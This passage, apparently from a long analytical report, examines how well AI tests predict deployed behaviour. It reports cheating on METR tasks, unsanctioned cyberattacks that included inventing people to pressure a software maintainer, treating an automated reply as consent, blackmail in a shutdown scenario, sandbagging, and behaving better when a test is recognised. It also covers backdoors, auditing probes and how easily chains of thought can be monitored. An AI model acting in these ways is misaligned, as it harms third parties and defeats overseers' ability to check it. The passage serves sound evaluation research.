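Changes of user or place may matter more than the passing of time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 by date, type of user and region. On a similarity measure where lower scores mean a bigger shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. They then trained 81 models on one slice of the data and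 compared each with a model trained on the slice it would have to handle. On average, the 81 models lost 73% of these comparisons. A model whose answers were only slightly worse each time would lose just as often, so the figure does not mean that quality fell by 73%. The result suggests some reason to doubt that the referral agent's record at one hospital would hold at another in a different region, though chat prompts are only a rough guide to doctors' letters.

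The theorem also requires the two models to give identical answers outside the condition. Real models rarely do, and a flaw usually causes some errors outside the condition too. For example, an agent that fails on the new format probably also makes mistakes on some similar old ones, which a careful tester might notice. However, most testers compare scores rather than individual answers, and different models often get equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training with changes as trivial as a different random seed. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which probe how a model handles a particular change in its inputs. This happened in medical imaging, predicting patients' risks from health records, image recognition and language.

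Two referral agents could likewise get the same score on 3,000 letters even if one uses the symptoms and the other relies on letterheads from the cancer clinic's usual correspondents. A stress test that swapped the letterheads would reveal the difference, but only if a tester thought to try it.

The hospital calculation used the most extreme value of *L*, with the agent failing on every letter in the new format and on no others. If it failed on one in ten of those letters, the bound would shrink to a tenth, about 12 serious errors a day. That is still more than the hospital would have expected from the rule of three.

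The cryptographic results seem furthest from ordinary practice. Kaneko (2026) gives an argument for why in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers attackers who plant a condition only through the labels on training examples, the usual method in research on language models. Training that can install a condition from labelled examples is also a way of learning it, so a condition too hard to learn this way is also too hard to plant. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the condition.

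Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's model followed it with 86% to 94% balanced accuracy, depending on the model, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was too hard to learn with this kind of training, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. By the same reasoning, a language model is unlikely to pick up a cryptographically hidden condition by accident. But this does little to help the hospital, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the condition, and a test that never included the new format provides no such examples.

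### Narrowing the gap

Srivastava's own remedy is to look inside the model. Suppose a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state, can flag when the dangerous condition is active. Let $\gamma$ be the probe's hit rate on cases that meet the condition, plus its rate of correctly passing the others, minus one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. To estimate the average loss in use to within *r*, with a chance of failure no greater than $\eta$, it is enough to have

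$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from real use, and as many again from tests. With a perfect probe, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is nearly a million of each. By the same inequality that the proof relies on, the hospital could reach that precision by having doctors mark about 18,000 letters from real use, without looking inside the model at all. The probe would save the doctors' time, since nobody needs to mark the letters from real use that it reads. But somebody has to establish how accurate it is on the condition in question, which again takes examples of the condition. And before release, nobody has samples from real use.

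The nearest substitute is recent use of an earlier system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details, and had the next model write a new reply at a chosen point in each. OpenAI used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

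The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the live product's. With a perfect copy of the live software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test with the right inputs can therefore still sample the wrong conditions if its tools behave differently from those in the live product.

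The hospital could use this method by running the agent on last month's letters, with the real booking system's responses but without sending any bookings. That would catch failures caused by letter formats already in circulation, but not those caused by a format that first arrives next month. Very rare failures would also still get through, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why a test can show that a system is able, but not that it is unable

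The unsampled conditions discussed so far concern the input. Tests for dangerous capabilities more often miss something a user might do, such as write a better prompt, add a new tool, or train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. If a model breaks into a test network, it can do at least that, but if it fails, another team might still get it to succeed. They cite a case in which a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt success rate at exploiting one class of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

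The lower bound has a limit too, since a program that had only stored the answers would also pass. Barnett and Thiergart accept that success on test tasks predicts success on similar tasks, but treat how far it carries over to the outside world as an open question. Still, one success shows that the model can do the task, while no number of failures shows that it can't, because an upper bound has to cover every method of drawing out the capability, including methods nobody has invented yet.

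A defender of capability testing can grant this and make a smaller claim, that a particular group of people will not get a particular capability out of the model before a particular date. To support this claim, testers try harder to draw out the capability than those people could, using a version of the model without safety training, more computing power and extra training on the dangerous task. They also require the model to fail at noticeably easier tasks, which leaves a margin for improvements in technique. The claim expires on the chosen date, and they test again.

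Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, testers only have to outdo the attackers, and that this is possible in principle, but they doubt that current testing achieves it. The testers' advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, and a government with large resources might match the testers anyway. They also think the argument fails for a system that pursues its own aims, because the system might use abilities that no tester brought out, or deliberately do badly on the test.

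Barnett and Thiergart also object to the safety margin, at least as some companies have used it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both relied on a "safety buffer", the idea that milder warning signs would appear in time for the developer to act before a dangerous capability arrived. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between the warning sign and the danger may be smaller than expected, or that the two may arrive together. AISI's mistaken forecast for its Zero Energy range supports their doubts.

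This objection is much stronger against forecasts about the next model than against a dated claim about the present one. With the model fixed, only the techniques and tools around it can improve, and past improvements give some idea of how much margin to leave. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that the margin should be wide, because one that allowed for success rates to double or triple would have been far too small.

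The hospital could make this kind of limited claim about attackers who hide instructions in referral letters. Suppose a red team knows the agent's standing instructions and makes thousands of attempts over a month, but never gets it to release another patient's records. That is reasonable evidence that an outsider who doesn't know the instructions will also fail over the next few months. It is much weaker evidence that a former employee of the software firm will fail, because they may know the instructions as well as the red team does.

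## Experiments on whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

To measure how far a test result moves when an ordinary condition changes, testers have to change the condition and run the test again. The hospital can't work this out from a proof that an unsampled condition could upset the result. Researchers have varied the software around a model, the realism of its surroundings and its belief that it is being tested. Few of the studies changed only one thing at a time, so some of the results are hard to interpret.

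### The same model with a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can reuse earlier work.

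| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness explains nearly all of the gap. At maximum effort, the score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. A tester using the Standard harness would conclude that the amount of reasoning matters a great deal, apart from an odd dip at the low setting, while one using the adapter would conclude that it hardly matters. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

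OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the same two features for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports of Astra's launch nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

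ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own software. A deployer needs a third score, measured with its own harness. If the referral agent starts a new session for each step (reading a letter, checking the record, booking a clinic) and keeps only a short note between sessions, a developer's score from a harness that preserves all the reasoning could greatly overstate the agent's performance.

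### One set of runs, three scores

Scoring rules can affect test results as much as software can. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

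| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR has few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more.

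Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes that a similar shortcut would exist, and be acceptable, outside the test. The runs where Sol cheated can't confirm either assumption, because they don't show what it would have done without the shortcut. Evaluators can close the loophole and run the task again, but a capable model may then find another.

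METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so the results of a propensity test depend on the set-up too.

### Attacks on the real internet, and in simulation

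In 122 runs on two cyber ranges, reported in August 2026, AISI gave agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. This access made the runs unusually realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

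Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that goes out of bounds in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of staying within them for nine runs. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

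AISI's study compared two ranges but didn't compare a live internet with a simulated one, so the runs can't show whether the realism changed what the models did. They do show that a model can behave this way when the people on the other end are real. AISI suspects several causes, including prompts that wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds in its own account that the prompt named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

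As in the Zero Energy test, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in the public products, but the models kept their safety training. To estimate how often the public products attack people, AISI would also need to know what share of attempted attacks the filters miss and how often customers set tasks that could lead to such attempts. Multiplying those rates could give a wrong estimate, because an agent that invents identities to fool a maintainer may also be harder for a filter to catch.

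In September AISI published a safer version of the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's testing issued at its release, describes the design. Astra worked on a difficult cyber task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and every tool, so Astra could not reach any real systems. The cyber classifiers were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

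OpenAI gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may reflect different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack. OpenAI's figure can be compared directly with the result after AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, which was 2 attacks in 500 runs. Chance can't explain a drop that large, so the clearer instruction prevented nearly all of the attacks in this scenario.

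Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead, even in some cases where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was automatic. A hospital could easily create the same situation. If the referral agent asks a clerk whether it may override a clinic's closed list and gets an out-of-office message, it might treat the message as consent.

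OpenAI's own test of Astra's respect for boundaries gave the opposite result. OpenAI built the test, called a honeypot, after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of software break-ins, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

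Astra therefore looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more than four times as likely as Sol to attack in AISI's. The tests differ in too many ways to show why. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and its effect may have carried over to a planted shortcut near the task but not to a stranger's software project. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks. A hospital that had read only one of the two results would badly misjudge which model respects limits.

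AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has recognised a simulation, the attacks are weak evidence about how it would behave on real networks. But a model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had declared parts of their environment simulated before acting against real targets. Anthropic says that in some of its own tests, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

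Realistic tests also put other people at risk. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its December tests on the Zero Energy range with the internet off. This protected outsiders, but it also meant the runs could not have revealed the behaviour AISI discovered in July.

### Recognising a test, and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured only whether models recognise tests. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the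 time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

These models were answering a direct question about whether they were being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, and recognising one may not change how it behaves.

In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the scenario looked like a test of their alignment, so they may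 have behaved better partly because they thought they were being tested.

Schoen and colleagues examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering its reasoning so that it did or did not treat the same scenario as a test. Covert actions became rarer when the models treated the scenario as a test and more common when they didn't, so some of the improvement seen in tests may not carry over to use. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't would not have shown that recognition affected behaviour, because an artificial scenario may both prompt the remark and give the model less reason to act covertly. The method is still limited, because a model may react to reasoning it would not have written, or recognise the test without writing anything down. Other researchers change a model's internal activations to address the second problem.

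Researchers have also trained models to hide bad behaviour during tests, which shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Apollo's tests of Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, fit that trend. At extra-high effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

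In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and the testing lasted only three days.

Some arithmetic shows how much the recognition could be hiding. Let *r* be the rate of misbehaviour in the test and *a* the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose that the scenario is equally tempting whether or not the model recognises it. Even if the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its rate when it doesn't can be no higher than

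$$\frac{r}{1-a}$$

With *r* at 0.17% and *a* at 50.6%, the limit is about 0.34%, far below Sol's 36%. For Astra to match Sol's rate, *a* would have to be about 99.5%, which means Astra would have to have recognised the test without mentioning it in nearly half of all runs. That seems unlikely but not absurd, because Apollo's percentages cover all of its scenarios, and this one may have been easier to recognise than the rest. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

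The formula doesn't apply when a model behaves worse because it recognises a test, which may have happened in AISI's simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave well because it expects a grade, or carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment. It therefore counts two things separately. "Metagaming" is any reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case of acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A second language model reads the reasoning and decides which cases qualify. OpenAI concedes that this judgement is an interpretation of text and doesn't establish cause.

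The hospital could run an experiment to establish whether signs of a test cause the agent to behave differently. It would choose letters that give the agent a reason to take a shortcut, such as skipping a slow check of the patient's record. It would run each letter in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test (a patient called Test Patient, a clinic that doesn't exist) and one with realistic details, and keep everything else the same. If the agent skips the check in 1% of the obvious tests and 2% of the realistic ones, the hospital needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the agent had not detected that the realistic version was also a test.

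METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. These positions are consistent if testers have separate evidence about whether a model recognises tests and hides its behaviour. Without that evidence, it can seem that no result could prove METR wrong. METR thinks evaluators can't get this evidence from ordinary tests before release and need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

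### Replaying real work

A tester can start from a real scenario instead of inventing a convincing one. OpenAI had already used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model would behave, and for Astra it extended the method to agents. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Both ran in the live product's harness. A language model simulated the tools' responses, using a reconstruction of the files the original agent had worked on.

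To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed Sol a replayed session with Astra beside the original and asked which was real. Sol chose the replay 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the replays were hard, but not impossible, to tell from the originals. The check depends on Sol's ability to spot differences, and Astra may detect signs that Sol misses.

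Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Realism therefore seems to have greatly reduced recognition of tests without eliminating it, though Apollo's tasks also differed in other ways. OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming, a broader measure, in the replays and in real use.

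OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was 57%. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from tasks where a model said it was being tested, but OpenAI only sorted runs by what the models had written and did not vary whether they believed they were being tested.

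More seriously, some of the 53% could be misbehaviour that the monitor didn't recognise. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. OpenAI also warns that its engineers' tasks differ from its customers', and treats the result as a signal about internal use.

The hospital has an easier job when it replays last month's letters, because doctors can judge each referral by the clinic and urgency the agent chose, without relying on the agent's explanation.

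## What inspecting a model's internals and reasoning can establish

When doctors check the referral agent's replayed work, they can see that it sent a patient to the wrong clinic, but not why. In ordinary booking software, an engineer could find the line that puts letters coded as suspected cancer in the urgent queue, but the agent's language model has no such line. Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model used in two of the experiments below, consists of about 70 billion weights and a short program that multiplies and adds them.

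As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. Each layer of the network does arithmetic on the list using the layer's weights and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list into a score for every word that could come next. An examiner with the weights can repeat this computation exactly and still not know how the model handles the topic of cancer, because one weight contributes to many unrelated outputs and a single behavior depends on many weights. Examiners have to infer what the numbers do, usually by running the model on chosen inputs and studying the activations. Most inspection, like testing, therefore depends on a sample of inputs.

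### Probes, features and written reasoning

A probe looks for one thing that the examiner has chosen in advance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how a team at AISI built one for deception. The team told a model to pretend to be an honest character or a dishonest one, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations. It then looked for numbers $w_i$ and $b$ that gave the dishonest character's activations $h_i$ a high score and the honest character's a low one:

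$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

The team applied the probe to new text by averaging its score over all the words and comparing that average with the scores for ordinary conversations.

A probe takes little compute, but a high score shows only that the model encodes the information. The model may not use it, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe on the referral agent might detect suspected cancer almost perfectly while the agent chose the queue based on the letterhead.

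Researchers who don't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into parts called features. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Its training penalises inaccurate sums and sums with many parts, so most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by collecting the passages where it is strongest and asking a person or another language model what those passages have in common. The resulting label may be wrong. The dictionary may also be missing something, because the sum never exactly equals the original activations.

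The third method needs no access to activations. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer uses a second model, called a monitor, to check this text for behavior such as trying to get around a restriction, and people review the cases it flags. The text is easy to read, but it is another output of the model and may not describe the computation behind the answer.

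### Blind audits

To test such methods, researchers plant a trait in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit at Anthropic (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Their model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, had certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

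Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. An outside auditor with the weights but no training data might have done much worse.

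Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors a harder problem. A red team at AISI trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they hid a capability by deliberately doing badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

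The blue team, which relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger called Cedar, which had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The team also wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers, including a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing.

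The deception probe gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many of the tests. But the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to act on it, partly because it also responded to harmless habits the red team had planted, such as using double negatives. The probe didn't work at all on the other sandbagger. The blue team discovered this during the game, when they told the model to sandbag and the probe's score didn't rise.

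In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer from a test restored its full performance. The team now identified Cedar, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, when coin tosses would average two and a half. The same training had raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less for a capability test, because the tester can train every model this way and use the higher score without deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

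The red and blue teams each had a handful of people, and the game used only five models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

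With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful addition, a black-box tool, raised this to 58.0%. The tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that used the target's activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they averaged three or four percentage points below chat alone.

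An extra tool can make an audit worse by giving the investigator false leads. One tool pushed the audited models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the models began reporting faults they didn't have. The audit success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Two black-box tools reached 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues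 conclude that finding relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

### Planted and natural traits

These success rates may not hold for a trait that nobody planted. A planted trait may be easier to find because a short, narrow round of training tends to leave a compact trace in the activations, whereas a trait that developed over the whole of training could be more diffuse. The auditors also know that there is a trait to find.

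Detection also depends heavily on how researchers plant the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. With the tool that continued plain text, the investigator found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on the document-trained models. On the conversation-trained models with the strongest training against confessing, that tool did only slightly better than chat, and the investigator's average success across all tools was 22.2%. Nobody knows whether a trait that arose naturally would be more like one planted through documents or one planted through conversations.

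A planted trait may also be harder to find. AISI's red team designed its models to defeat the blue team, which ordinary training does not do. It also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models could sandbag without planning it in writing. Taylor and colleagues think that a model which worked out for itself that it should sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought, or might be harder to catch because it could adapt to the auditors. Their setup is closest to the case of a dishonest developer.

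For the hospital, a natural trait might be a slight preference for clinics that answer booking requests quickly, which the agent learned because those bookings counted as successes in training. No document in the training data would describe this preference, and the agent would have no reason to hide it. Auditors might find it easily if they thought to look for it.

### Words the model doesn't write

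Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, gives examiners a list of words and needs no labelled examples. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer, at that word and every later one, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers $J$, and multiplying it by the activations $h$ gives a score for each word in the vocabulary:

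$$\text{word scores} = W\,\text{norm}(Jh)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix used in the model's final multiplication, and "norm" is a standard rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations tend to make the model output, immediately or later, averaged across many contexts.

In one internal session, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in an operating system's core code, failed to find one and decided to insert a fake. The word "panic" appeared in the readout of the model's internals when its plan changed, and "fake" appeared there before the model had written anything about deception.

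In the strongest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's activations as well as reading them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which by the rule of three would normally put the rate below about 1.7%. But the readout included words such as "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words from the activations. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

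Removing the directions goes further than altering what a model has written about being tested, because it also affects recognition that the model never puts into words. Seven per cent is not an estimate of the rate in real use, since the removal may disturb the model in other ways. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, but the clean result in the original test clearly depended in part on the model recognising the test.

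The lens also worked on Marks and colleagues' model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared for a version without the hidden objective. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and were checking for those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice them among the other words in each list, such as "chat" and "assistant", and then guess what they meant, which is the step where the investigator in *AuditBench* failed.

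A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its readout contained words like "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests but not on other requests, so an inspection that used only the other requests would have found nothing wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also expect the lens to miss ideas that have no single-word name and behaviour that has become automatic through practice. They do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

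### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause of an answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint favoring a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The score is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

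*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, and reading the reasoning as well would have reduced that to 11.8%. A 2025 Anthropic study cited in the paper found that models scored as low as 25% on acknowledging some types of hint.

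These figures depend on counting reasoning as unfaithful when it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. Suppose a referral letter says that a senior consultant suspects cancer, which leads the agent to recheck the blood results and choose the urgent queue. If the agent's reasoning discusses only the blood results, it is incomplete, but those results may still have determined the choice. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it.

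Relying on a chain of thought as an explanation is still risky, but many researchers do it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that nearly a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among medical AI papers, the share was 38% (16 of 42).

Safety may require only monitorability, a less demanding property than faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates the two, with monitorability being how well a monitor can detect a given kind of behaviour from the information available to it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a similar case and suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses to plan and remember intermediate steps. A model can copy a professor's answer without a scratchpad, so a hint can easily influence its answer without appearing in the chain of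 thought. But it probably needs one to plan a complicated attack, in which case the plan would appear in the text. METR's experiments suggested that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

### Astra's shorter reasoning

How much protection comes from reading a model's chain of thought depends on how much the model can do without it, and that has been changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that the results show the importance of auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

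According to the system card, OpenAI tested monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The reasoning-only monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length.

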